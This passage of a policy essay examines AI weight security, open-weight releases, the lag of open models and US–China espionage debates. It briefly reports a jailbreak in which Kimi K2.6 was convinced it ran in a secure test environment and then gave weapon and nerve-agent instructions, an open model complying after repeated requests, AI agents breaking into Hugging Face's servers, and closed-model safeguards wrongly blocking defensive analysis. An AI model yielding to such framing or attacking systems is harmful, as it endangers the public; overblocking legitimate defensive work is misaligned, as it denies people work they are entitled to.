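Anthropic has largely kept the lowest tier but loosened the higher ones. It plans to maintain its ASL-3 protections whatever its rivals do, and they exceed what it recommends to everyone else for comparable models. In 2023, Anthropic intended to stop training if it reached ASL-4 without the right protections, and its sketch of those protections included making theft prohibitively costly for states. In 2026, it only recommends security against states and says it can't commit to that unilaterally. Anthropic removed protection against powerful insiders from ASL-3 and has since restored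 it to the policy, but only as a recommendation for the most capable models.

Some of Anthropic's promises to delay now depend on its competitors. If Anthropic has or will soon have a model that can automate AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. A single careless competitor close to the frontier would therefore release Anthropic from both promises. The company says it would still strongly consider a pause in other circumstances.

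Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem. If it stopped to build better protections while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. This is a serious argument against pausing unilaterally, but a weaker one against promising better security, because a company that protects its weights also protects its lead. Such a promise could have the same effect as a pause only if the necessary security didn't exist yet, or if it slowed research so much that the company fell behind. RAND's estimate that SL5, the highest level, might take five years suggests that this could well happen at that level. It is less clear that it would happen at SL4.

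GovAI, a research organisation, concluded in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that it was better for Anthropic to be honest about its constraints than to retain promises it wouldn't keep. GovAI also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

Anthropic has replaced some of its old promises with a published roadmap of safety goals and regular Risk Reports. The goals are not binding, but Anthropic promises to report openly on whether it meets them. By April 2026 it had launched its ambitious security research projects and replaced the goal of starting them with more detailed goals. The Risk Reports describe the protections in place, and Anthropic must either keep those protections as described or report significant changes. An outside reviewer must examine a report if it covers a model that can automate AI research and Anthropic has removed important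 information from the public version.

In July 2026, Anthropic also stopped promising to show its complete Risk Reports to all staff with regular clearance. It now promises to show them to at least 200 employees, because some of the information is too sensitive to share throughout a fast-growing company. This should make the information harder to steal, but fewer employees can check whether the company's public statements about its security are true.

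## Open-weight releases and the protection of closed weights

Google's framework lets the company publish a model's weights if it decides that the benefits outweigh the risks. Several other companies that promised the White House in 2023 to guard their weights have also published some. Whether it makes sense to protect some weights from spies while publishing similar ones depends mostly on how far the published models are behind the guarded ones.

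### LLaMA, from leak to policy

Meta announced LLaMA in February 2023 and let approved researchers and government organisations download it. On 3 March, about a week after Meta began taking requests, someone posted the model on the forum 4chan, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. Vice said this was the first time a major technology company's proprietary AI model had leaked to the public, Guzman noted in *Meta’s large language model leak awakens debate over open or closed A.I* (2023). Every approved researcher received a complete copy and could pass it on, so the model could leak without a break-in.

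In June 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the leading Democrat and Republican on a subcommittee for privacy and technology, asked Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to explain the release of LLaMA. In their U.S. Senate letter (2023), they accepted that open models let more people look for flaws and could stop a few companies from dominating AI. But they thought that, for now, a company could respond to abuse more effectively if it ran the model itself. They noted that ChatGPT refused to write a note pretending to be someone's son in need of money, while LLaMA complied.

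The senators also thought Meta should have expected the leak. They asked how many researchers it had approved, how it had vetted them, and whether it had considered letting them use the model on Meta's own machines. Experts told VentureBeat that the letter threatened open-source AI. Meta reaffirmed its commitment to open science.

Six weeks later, Meta published the weights of Llama 2 for anyone to download. The promise Meta made to the White House that month allowed this because it covered only "proprietary and unreleased" weights.

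By July 2024, Zuckerberg was citing the risk of theft as a reason to release model weights. Slashdot's *Open Source AI Better for US as China Will Steal Tech Anyway* quotes his claim that America's adversaries are "great at espionage", that stealing a model that fits on a thumb drive is relatively easy, and that most technology companies are far from making it harder. He concluded that closing models would not keep them from China and would mainly disadvantage American allies and smaller organisations. The thumb drive is realistic, since Meta's largest model that month had 405 billion parameters, which take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each.

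Zuckerberg takes poor security as given, though companies could improve it. He also equates theft by one actor with release to everyone. If a Chinese agency secretly steals a model, criminals still don't have it. Zuckerberg could reply that universities and small businesses don't have it either, so the disagreement is partly about whether those groups would do more good with the model than criminals would do harm.

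Zuckerberg has since become more selective. In July 2025 he wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source", according to Fortune (2025). In August 2026 Meta published Muse Glimmer, a model small enough to run on a computer with one graphics card, and Zuckerberg promised bigger ones soon, according to Reuters. But Epoch AI lists Muse Spark, which Meta released in April 2026, as available only through the company's servers. Like Meta, OpenAI mostly publishes the weights of its weaker models and withholds those of its best. In August 2025 it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, and two days later it released the much stronger GPT-5 without its weights.

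### The Commerce Department's answer

Biden's executive order of October 2023 made companies report how they protected their weights. It also told the Commerce Department to study models whose weights anyone could download. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) took on the study and received 332 public comments. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, which NTIA published in July 2024, recommended that the government monitor open-weight models but not restrict them for the time being. NTIA judged the evidence too weak either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently.

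NTIA considered only marginal risks and benefits, meaning those that publishing the weights would add. A risk had to meet three conditions:

1. It is greater if the model's weights are public than if they are closed.
2. It is greater than the risk from smaller AI models and from other technology, such as search engines.
3. It goes beyond the risk from models whose weights are already public.

The marginal risk from a new open-weight model that writes convincing scam emails is small, because closed models and older open ones can write them too. But if the new model can find serious software flaws that no earlier open model could find, and closed models of similar ability would refuse the request or report the user, the risk meets all three conditions.

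The test prevents officials from blaming open models for dangers that exist anyway. NTIA added that the existence of other unsafe systems doesn't make it wise to publish another. But the third condition has a weakness, because each release raises the baseline for the next. Ten small steps might all pass even if nobody would have approved them as a single large one.

NTIA itself also noted that researchers mostly study models that are already public, so they may prove a danger only after the release that caused it. It wanted officials to watch the best closed models for early warning and to measure the "policymaking runway", the time between a closed model gaining an ability and an open one matching it. The government could restrict an ability effectively only during that time. Weight security helps to preserve it, since a thief who publishes a frontier model's weights shortens it.

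An appendix illustrates how officials might decide. They might consider restricting certain models if AI let someone with a specialised master's degree build a weapon from materials that a specialist supplier could legally sell to anyone. They could also restrict the materials. If the work still required a doctorate and heavily regulated supplies, they might do nothing.

NTIA admitted that the government lacked the capacity to monitor many of these risks or respond to them. It also warned that American restrictions could drive researchers abroad and achieve little unless other countries adopted them too. Six months later, Trump revoked the order that commissioned the report. His administration's 2026 voluntary testing framework doesn't cover open models so far, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

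### The arguments for and against release

Supporters of open release make three main arguments. More people can find and fix a model's flaws if they can examine its weights. Defenders need models as good as the attackers'. If a few companies control all the best models, they have too much power, and a failure at one of them affects everyone. On this view, publishing weights makes the world safer if these benefits outweigh the extra misuse.

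Critics of open-weight releases point out that a developer can't recall published weights, keep their safeguards in place, or ban people who misuse them. They also argue that some abilities help attackers more than defenders. If so, a single mistaken release could do lasting harm.

Supporters of open-weight releases have a good example from 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack, the safeguards on closed models such as Claude Opus wrongly flagged the work as an attack and blocked it. CBS News reported that Hugging Face used open-weight models instead. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, told The Next Web that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. A critic replied that hospitals can't adapt as fast as ransomware gangs, which can change their tactics in a week.

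The critic's point about speed has some support. In October 2026, researchers at Epoch AI used GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to study security fixes that Mozilla had published for the Firefox browser but not yet sent to users. The model turned the fixes into working attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Publishing a fix is normally a benefit of open software, but here it also revealed where the flaws were. The experiment doesn't show that attackers gain more than defenders overall, because Mozilla could use the same model to find flaws first.

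Much of what the two sides believe is compatible. Scrutiny can improve a released model even though nobody can withdraw it. They disagree over who gains more from a particular ability, and the answer may differ between cybersecurity and biology. A company can still publish a withheld model that turns out to be harmless, but it can't take back a dangerous one it has published. This favours testing before release, though waiting also leaves power with the companies that hold the closed models.

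### If open models soon catch up

Protecting a closed model's weights may seem pointless if a free model will soon match whatever is stolen, and estimates suggest the wait is short. Epoch AI compares open and closed models on an index that combines many benchmarks. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), measured hacking ability, partly with a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) measured how long open models took to pass two closed ones at coding, research and office work.

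| Estimate | Abilities | Lag of the best open-weight models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Cloutier and colleagues, August 2026 | Work by AI agents | 4.8 and 6 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

It isn't clear whether open models' lag behind closed models is shrinking. Cloutier and colleagues divided the history of language models into three eras and found that in each new era, open models took about half as long as in the one before to match the era's first leading closed model. AISI found that the lag in hacking had fallen from the 6 to 10 months it measured through most of 2025. But Epoch AI's estimate of the overall lag grew slightly. These findings can all be true, because Epoch AI averages the lag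 over every day of a period, while Cloutier and colleagues time how long it takes to pass one fixed model.

The general estimates of open models' lag are probably too low, because open models tend to do worse on private tests, whose questions developers can't train them on. *How far behind are open models?* puts the lag at 8 to 10 months on private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months on public ones. Cloutier and colleagues preferred Claude Fable 5 for their own work, even though the open model Kimi K3 might score higher on their tests.

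As an example, suppose open-weight models lag closed ones by six months, which is a reasonable round figure. A rival that steals a closed model's weights on release day gets the model six months before it could have downloaded an equivalent, so the leader loses six months of its lead over that rival. If the theft happens four months after release, the leader loses two months. After six months, the rival gains almost nothing from the theft, and there is little reason to keep guarding those weights.

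The published estimates compare only released models, but a developer has a model before releasing it. A thief who takes the weights as soon as training ends therefore gains the time between the end of training and release, plus the lag after release. Cloutier and colleagues report that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. For Anthropic's Mythos, they assume that training ended in mid-February 2026, 114 days before the release of Fable 5. With a lag of 183 days, the thief would gain 297 days (nearly ten months) for Mythos, or 401 days (more than thirteen months) with GPT-4's delay.

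Faster progress in open models shortens only g, the public lag. If that lag fell to four months, or 122 days, a theft of Mythos at the end of training would still have erased a lead of 236 days, almost half of it from the period before release. As the public lag shrinks, a larger share of the value of weight security comes from protecting unreleased models.

These calculations also assume a single theft. Cloutier and colleagues found that OpenAI and Anthropic released a model every 51 days on average during the most recent of their three eras. At that pace, a stolen model soon falls behind the frontier, but an intruder who stays in the network can keep up by taking each new one.

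Whether a few months of protection are worth the expense depends on why a developer secures its weights. The argument from misuse weakens most when open-weight models catch up, because a criminal can wait and download an equivalent. Security then only delays the danger, though AISI considers the delay useful because it gives defenders with access to the best closed models time to prepare. A developer in the position Bostrom describes, which needs six months to build a control mechanism, could lose all its time for that work if it lost a six-month lead.

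Open models won't necessarily catch up with closed ones. In April 2026, two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had measured, and AISI declined to predict whether open models would make similar jumps. The safeguards on open models would probably do little to slow an attacker. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's tasks, but it complied when testers asked again a few times.

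### The letter of July 2026

In July 2026, officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Fortune (2026) reported that a coalition led by Nvidia and Microsoft published a letter on 24 July urging policymakers to support open models, and that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared the letter in his first post on X to argue against a ban.

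Reported numbers of signatories differ because companies kept joining. AI News (2026) counted two dozen on the first day, and CBS News later reported more than 70. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) gave 235 on 2 August. The copy of the letter on Microsoft's website, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), lists more than 270 as of 3 August.

The signatories included Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, five of the seven companies that had made the first promises to protect unreleased weights in 2023. Signing didn't oblige them to publish anything, so they could support other companies' open models and keep their own best weights secret.

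The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because developers lose control of them and modified versions are hard to trace. They oppose a ban for most of the usual reasons for supporting openness. They also argue that closed models aren't inherently safe, partly because attackers can breach them. This is true, but the possibility of a breach is a weak reason to give everyone the same access in advance, and a better reason to keep the whole economy from depending on a few closed models.

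Anthropic didn't sign, and a few days later Dario Amodei replied on its website that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and that those without dangerous abilities were "a public good". Banning American businesses from using open-weight models would do nothing about terrorists or hackers, since the ban probably wouldn't apply to them. It would also do nothing about Amodei's greatest fear, that an authoritarian government would build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for conquest or repression, because the most dangerous model might be one that the Chinese government trained in secret and never published.

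Amodei agreed with the signatories that open models widen access and give customers more control, but disagreed that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He worried that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years to produce. He wanted compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, so that evidence would settle the question before each release. The tests would have to be global and include China to work, which he thought might be possible for biological weapons.

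His other two proposals were tighter controls on chips and action against industrial-scale distillation. He did not propose better protection of closed weights, though a government that stole a frontier model could partly get around both measures.

### Removing an ability before release

Developers might be able to release models that keep most of their abilities but lack the dangerous ones. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests is a weak way to do this, because the abilities are still there. In a week-long test, the AI security company Mindgard got past the safeguards of Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Mindgard convinced the model that it was running in a secure test environment, and the model then produced bomb-making instructions and a recipe for the nerve agent sarin, CBS News reported.

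A model can't provide dangerous knowledge it doesn't have. In 2024, NTIA suggested that developers might weaken a model's dangerous abilities before publishing it, but noted how little anyone knew about which safeguards would work. It also noted that people can train open models further on specialised data, so someone with the right data might be able to restore a missing ability. In his reply to the July letter, Amodei mentioned research by Anthropic and AE Studio on "modular training strategies" as a possible way to make open models safer. He thought testing should determine whether such methods reduce the risk enough.

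If such methods work and open developers adopt them, open models could catch up in most capabilities but stay behind in the most dangerous ones. Stealing a closed model would then be one of the few ways to get those dangerous capabilities without safeguards, so protecting its weights would matter for longer than the general estimates suggest.

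## Lab security as a matter of US–China competition

Before 2024, people who wanted better lab security worried about terrorists, criminals and careless competitors as well as foreign governments. From mid-2024, the public most often heard that labs needed better security because China would steal America's best AI. Members of Congress raised this concern in letters and reports, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic warned about industrial espionage.

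Much of the change happened within five months. In March 2024, American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Chinese engineer who had worked at Google, with stealing AI secrets. In June, a former OpenAI employee published a long essay arguing that AI companies were practically giving their technology to the Chinese Communist Party. In July, The New York Times revealed that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messages the year before. The Star, a Malaysian newspaper, ran the story as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024). The Honolulu Star-Advertiser named China in its headline, *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024), although nobody had linked the hacker to China.

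The argument about China probably spread further than the older arguments because it rests on fewer assumptions. An official who doubts that AI could ever escape human control can still object to a rival taking American technology.

### Aschenbrenner's case for locking down the labs

The June essay was *Situational Awareness*, a book-length work by Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI on controlling AI much more capable than people. He set out his views on security in the chapter *Lock Down the Labs*. The argument goes roughly like this:

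1. Within a few years, AI will decide which countries are strongest.
2. America's lead in AI consists largely of model weights and algorithmic secrets.
3. AI companies can't keep either from a state that is determined to steal them.
4. Unless security improves a great deal, the United States will lose its lead whatever else it does.

Aschenbrenner thought companies might build AGI by about 2027. AI could then take over AI research and quickly produce superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost everything. He worried most that China might steal a model capable of AI research just as this process began. China could then start the same process, and both countries would feel forced to skip safety work.

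*AI Timelines and National Security* (Kannegieter, 2024) argued that Aschenbrenner's case for imminent AGI rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. That objection has weakened as AI has improved. It is harder to judge whether superintelligence would decide a military contest, since a country also needs factories, energy and armed forces to use what it invents. Aschenbrenner partly accepted this. He thought China might build data centres faster than the United States, and could then win with models that were only as good as American ones.

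He worried more about the theft of algorithmic secrets than the theft of weights. He didn't think stealing GPT-4 would help China much, but he thought weight security mattered because companies would need it by the time they had AGI, and it would take years to build. He thought algorithmic secrets needed protection immediately, because researchers were already developing the methods that would lead to AGI.

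He estimated that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of about 3.2 (half an order of magnitude) each year. Over four years that is a factor of 100, so a country with all the secrets could match a country without them that had 100 times the computing power. He guessed that American export controls on chips had made computing about three times as expensive for Chinese companies. By these figures, leaking a single year's algorithmic progress would cancel the effect of the controls.

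Rivals can discover methods for themselves, which weakens this argument. Aschenbrenner expected the leading American companies to pull far ahead once they stopped publishing, and open models to fall behind. A commenter on *How did Leo do?*, a later discussion of the essay's predictions, judged this prediction wrong because DeepSeek and Qwen models were only about three to six months behind the frontier. The same commenter thought Aschenbrenner was on track about AI's abilities and spending. Other readers disputed the verdict on open models.

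To show what states can do, Aschenbrenner listed past operations, such as breaking into an isolated nuclear programme and taking over an iPhone with only its phone number. He also cited an unnamed security expert, who thought that if stealing AGI weights were China's top priority, it could probably succeed even against a private company's all-out effort to protect them. The expert thought only something close to a government project could bring the chance below 10%.

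But a list of successful operations leaves out the failures, and Aschenbrenner himself gave a good counterexample. Employees of quantitative trading firms could reveal their employer's advantage in an hour's conversation, yet the firms mostly keep their secrets. He also quoted the investor Marc Andreessen, who said he assumed China was downloading all American AI research and code every night. If that were true, it would be surprising that Chinese models stayed months behind, although a chip shortage could explain some of the gap.

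### Whether security is worth the delay

Critics told Aschenbrenner that strict security would slow American companies too much. He replied that the United States would be better off moving at 90% speed and keeping its advantage than moving at full speed and having everything stolen. He considered this a collective action problem, because any company that slowed down alone would lose out. He also expected the government to impose a sudden crackdown eventually, which would be more disruptive than improving security gradually.

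His comparison assumes that theft would transfer practically everything. Suppose instead that American companies make one unit of progress a year, while Chinese companies make 0.6 units on their own and gain another 0.3 by stealing. The American lead grows by 0.1 units a year. Security that stops all theft but slows American progress by a tenth would raise that growth to 0.3. But if theft contributes only 0.05 units, the same security would reduce the growth from 0.35 to 0.3. The security makes the lead grow faster only if theft adds more than 0.1 units a year, a tenth of the American pace. Nobody has published a credible estimate of how much theft adds.

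Aschenbrenner wanted a lead of one or two years instead of one or two months, partly so that a developer could spend an extra six months on alignment research at the critical time. Bostrom had made much the same argument in 2016. Aschenbrenner also pointed out that weak security could let North Korea or terrorists, as well as China, steal dangerous models.

Aschenbrenner's best historical example comes from 1940, when the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish measurements showing that graphite might work in a nuclear reactor. The next year, the German physicist Walther Bothe measured graphite incorrectly. Without Fermi's figures to correct him, the German project turned to heavy water, which Aschenbrenner believed doomed it. The example shows how much withholding one result can matter, but it applies less well to AI, where many companies can run similar experiments and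 check a rival's claims against a working product.

He recommended starting with measures that companies could take themselves, such as those of secretive hedge funds. Perhaps a few dozen people at each company really needed the details of a given breakthrough, so the company could vet and monitor them closely. Protection against an all-out Chinese effort would require much more:

- data centres cut off from the internet and guarded like military bases, including those that run finished models
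- researchers with security clearances who work in shielded rooms and have less freedom to leave
- approval from several people before anyone runs code
- constant test attacks by the NSA or a similar agency

Aschenbrenner thought there was still time, because the Chinese leadership probably hadn't yet grasped how important AGI would be. In his view, American security only had to improve faster than Chinese spying intensified. In the talk *Security*, a leader of the SL5 Task Force describes a group of around 40 people from across the industry who have since begun working to give American companies the option of RAND's highest security level within three years.

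He also predicted that American companies would leak key AGI breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months, a period that ended in June 2026. No public evidence shows that this happened, but successful spies would have kept it secret.

### Leaving superpowers able to spy

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang also treated AI as a matter of national security but reached nearly the opposite conclusion about Chinese spies. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran Scale AI at the time. They wanted companies to keep weights from terrorists and from employees who might publish them for ideological reasons, but they considered security against a superpower "implausible" and thought attempting it could do harm.

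Hendrycks and colleagues expected superpowers to restrain each other by threatening sabotage, an arrangement they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one country tried to build superintelligence and dominate the rest, its rivals would spy on the project and disrupt it, first with covert cyberattacks and, in the extreme case, by bombing data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues included the theft of weights among the covert steps a country might take against a rival's project.

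In the deterrence system that *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes, some vulnerability is useful. A country that can observe its rival's projects is less likely to attack one by mistake, while a project that nobody can observe or disrupt might provoke an attack before it is finished. The paper therefore advises countries not to harden their largest data centres against each other, whereas Aschenbrenner wanted them guarded like military bases.

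They also thought that publishing the weights of a model able to help make weapons of mass destruction might be far worse than a superpower stealing the weights. China has reasons not to start a pandemic, but a terrorist group may not.

Their middle position has a practical problem. If Chinese intelligence steals an American model, the weights will be only as secure as the agency holding them, and terrorists could steal or buy them from it. The threat of sabotage also has to be believable. A country that can secretly copy a rival's model may prefer that to sabotage, because theft gives it a model as well as information.

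### A fictional theft in 2027

*AI 2027* describes what might happen if deterrence failed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-writers published it in April 2025 as their best guess about the near future, while stressing that it was only one possibility. In the scenario, an American company called OpenBrain leads a Chinese company called DeepCent by about six months. By mid-2026, OpenBrain has reached RAND's SL3, which should stop criminal gangs and most insiders but not states.

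In the fictional scenario AI 2027, Chinese intelligence agencies can steal some of the US company OpenBrain's algorithmic secrets fairly easily. Stealing a model of several terabytes is much harder, and the agencies expect only one chance, because OpenBrain will notice and tighten its security. They have to choose between stealing the current model and waiting for a better one that might be too well protected. They wait, and in February 2027 they steal Agent-2, which can triple the pace of OpenBrain's algorithmic research.

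The theft narrows the race because China can now run the same AI researchers, though on far fewer chips. The American president orders retaliatory cyberattacks on DeepCent, but they do little damage because China has already moved much of its computing into an isolated, well-guarded zone. Both countries then move military forces around Taiwan. The story illustrates a risk in the strategy of Hendrycks and colleagues, which works only while each side can sabotage the other.

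*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) gave the reasoning behind these events. Romeo Dean, one of the scenario's writers, estimated that about 1,000 employees at a leading American company could work with its weights at the end of 2024, and that about 0.5% of the people with important secrets, or five in 1,000, were leaking them to China, as spies or under pressure. Dean based the percentage roughly on the number of spies in the Manhattan Project, so it is a guess by analogy.

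Dean thought secrets would be much harder to protect than weights, because a useful leak might be only a kilobyte of text while the weights were about 2 terabytes. He described this as a difference of about a million times, though his figures give two billion. In anonymous polls he ran at workshops, security professionals strongly agreed that a state would steal a leading American model before 2030. People who attend AI security workshops know more about theft than most people do, but they may also be more worried about it.

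In the scenario, the theft isn't set to happen until February 2027, 22 months after publication. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at about 65% of the pace the scenario predicted. By mid-2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put the figure at 70–90%. At 70–90% of the predicted pace, the theft would happen between spring and late autumn 2027.

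The timing of espionage doesn't necessarily follow the pace of AI research, however, and the scenario has been less accurate about the politics leading to the theft than about the automation of coding. In the story, China's government begins merging its AI companies in mid-2026 and makes the race a national priority. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* grades this as a miss, though its writers say they aren't experts on China. They say the predicted six-month Chinese lag seems about right. They doubt that Anthropic and OpenAI have reached SL3, because the companies aren't yet secure against their own AI agents, but say that weights in particular may be better protected.

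### What the public record shows

In early 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details from a forum where employees discussed new technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI built and stored its models. OpenAI told its staff and board that April, but not the public or the FBI. According to SecurityWeek's *Hacker Stole Secrets From OpenAI* (2024), the company thought the hacker was acting alone and posed no threat to national security, and it found that no customer or partner information had been stolen.

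Fortune (2024) reported that the break-in led Aschenbrenner to warn the board that OpenAI wasn't doing enough to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets. OpenAI fired him in spring 2024 but denied that the warning was the reason. If one person could read those discussions, a state agency presumably could have too. The incident is therefore decent evidence that OpenAI's secrets were poorly protected in 2023, but it is no evidence that China took them and little evidence about how secure the weights were.

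The Ding case involves China but not model weights. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The pages described Google's AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer. Meanwhile, he was discussing a senior job at one Chinese company and founding another, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

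Ding pasted text from Google's files into the notes application on his work laptop and turned the notes into PDFs. Aschenbrenner took this as proof of how easily an employee could steal from the AI company that probably had the best security. That is a fair reading for documents, but less so for model weights. A model of several hundred gigabytes can't be pasted into a notes application, and a company can restrict access to weights much more tightly than access to the manuals its engineers use every day.

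In January 2026, a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The FBI called it the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage. Seven months later the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage counts. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) explained that these counts required proof that Ding intended to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would. Ding had applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai and hoped to work with state-controlled organisations, but Chhabria thought this showed only "an intent to make money off the Chinese government", according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

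On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to a day less than 12 months in prison. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, Chhabria thought the usual range of zero to six months was too lenient for such a brazen theft. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* concluded that without the espionage counts, the case was "serious but ordinary". The Justice Department is appealing the acquittal on those counts.

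The US government still treats the matter as a geopolitical one. On 19 October, the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan and four other Chinese companies, including MiraclePlus, which it accused of providing Zhisuan's first funding. MiraclePlus denies investing, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* (2026). China's commerce ministry called the sanctions "egregious" and promised unspecified countermeasures. It attributed the country's progress in AI to long-term research, investment and open cooperation rather than stolen trade secrets, as Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reported.

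Nobody has publicly documented China stealing the weights of a closed frontier model. State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) still lists the theft of a closed model's complete weights in an AI-led cyberattack as something that might happen the following year. RAND's experts warned that most serious state operations never become public, so the lack of known cases is only weak evidence that none has occurred. Without a known case, the argument for protecting weights from China depends on what China could do and on what it has done in other industries.

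### DeepSeek and distillation

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through problems step by step before answering. It performed about as well as the reasoning model OpenAI had first shown about four months earlier. DeepSeek published the weights and explained how it trained the model. OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models.

R1 supports part of Aschenbrenner's argument. It showed that clever methods can partly make up for a shortage of chips, and that Chinese engineers could make good use of anything they stole. It also showed how short the American lead was, so even a theft that saved a few months could matter.

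But R1 is poor evidence that China depends on theft. Aschenbrenner had named reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, as one of the breakthroughs that America could still deny China. DeepSeek had a working version within eight months of his essay. The method may have leaked, but it's also possible, and simpler, that OpenAI showed the approach worked and DeepSeek's researchers found their own way to do it. In that case, perfect security at OpenAI wouldn't have stopped them unless the company had also kept its product secret.

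DeepSeek's success also gave companies a reason to spend less on security. Dean expected American companies to make it less of a priority in 2025, because an almost equally good model was free. Politicians tended to conclude the opposite, that a small lead needed better protection. Both conclusions can be right, because a company can spend less on protecting models that a free one already matches and still protect its unreleased models better.

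The distillation disputes of 2026 confused the issue further. In February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using fraudulent accounts to distill Claude. If the accusation is accurate, the companies broke Anthropic's rules on a large scale and saved themselves research. That would also support the claim that Chinese developers want what American developers have.

It doesn't show that anyone got into Anthropic's systems or copied its weights. The answers left through the same connection as every other customer's, so an isolated network for the weights or a limit on bulk transfers would not have stopped them. Defences against distillation include checking who customers are and looking for suspicious patterns in their questions. Calling both distillation and weight theft "theft by China" may win support for action, but a government could then spend heavily on one and do nothing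 about the other.

### Objections to the language of a race

Some critics think this way of arguing for security is dangerous. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a critique from July 2024, says that *Situational Awareness* helps to create the race between nations that it describes. It draws on the work of Nathan Sears, who argued that countries failed to remove threats to humanity's survival in the twentieth century because they treated them as matters of national defence. If Americans believe that the first country to build superintelligence will dominate the world, they have a reason to hurry, and so do Chinese leaders who hear them say so.

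Aschenbrenner responds that the danger exists whether or not anyone talks about it, and that a secure lead would let the United States move more carefully. China's behaviour so far gives the critics only limited support. Two years after the essay, its government apparently hadn't merged the country's AI companies or started the kind of crash programme imagined in *AI 2027*. The effect on the United States is harder to measure, since companies were already spending enormous sums for commercial reasons.

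Another objection is that protecting labs from a foreign state invites control by their own government. Aschenbrenner wanted the government's help partly because only it could subject employees to intensive vetting and threaten to imprison them for leaks. An agency with those powers would have great influence over what a company built and who could criticise it. Yudkowsky had worried in 2017 that he could find no organisation he would trust with such power. Aschenbrenner acknowledged that the government's security record was imperfect, but thought nobody else had the necessary expertise.

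Much of the harm from tighter security would fall on Chinese-born researchers. At most American AI companies, more than a tenth of the researchers are Chinese citizens, according to Hendrycks and colleagues, and many others would struggle to get a security clearance. Forcing them out would send skilled people to competitors abroad, as happened when the United States deported Qian Xuesen. The Ding ruling is a useful caution because it distinguishes a man who wanted to profit in China from an agent of its government. Controls that apply to everyone, such as requiring two people to approve access to the weights, can help companies avoid some of this harm and also work against thieves nobody suspected.

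Better weight security doesn't have to make it harder for the two countries to agree on limits, though talk of a race could. Zhipu, a Chinese company, promised at Seoul in 2024 to protect its unreleased weights, as its American competitors did. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the United States cooperated with both China and the Soviet Union on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons out of self-interest, and they think keeping dangerous models from terrorists could be a similar shared aim. Both governments would also need good weight security if they ever agreed to hold back a dangerous model, since either could otherwise break the agreement by stealing the other's copy.

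## US lawmakers and the theft of models, 2023 to 2026

Witnesses have warned Congress since April 2023 that foreign governments could steal American AI models. Members of both parties agreed, held hearings and wrote letters about the threat. By early December 2026, Congress had enacted two provisions that deal directly with such theft. One directs the NSA to write guidance, and the other directs the Pentagon to set security rules for the companies that supply it with AI. No federal law requires AI companies in general to protect their weights, and the broadest duty so far comes from California.

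### What witnesses said in 2023

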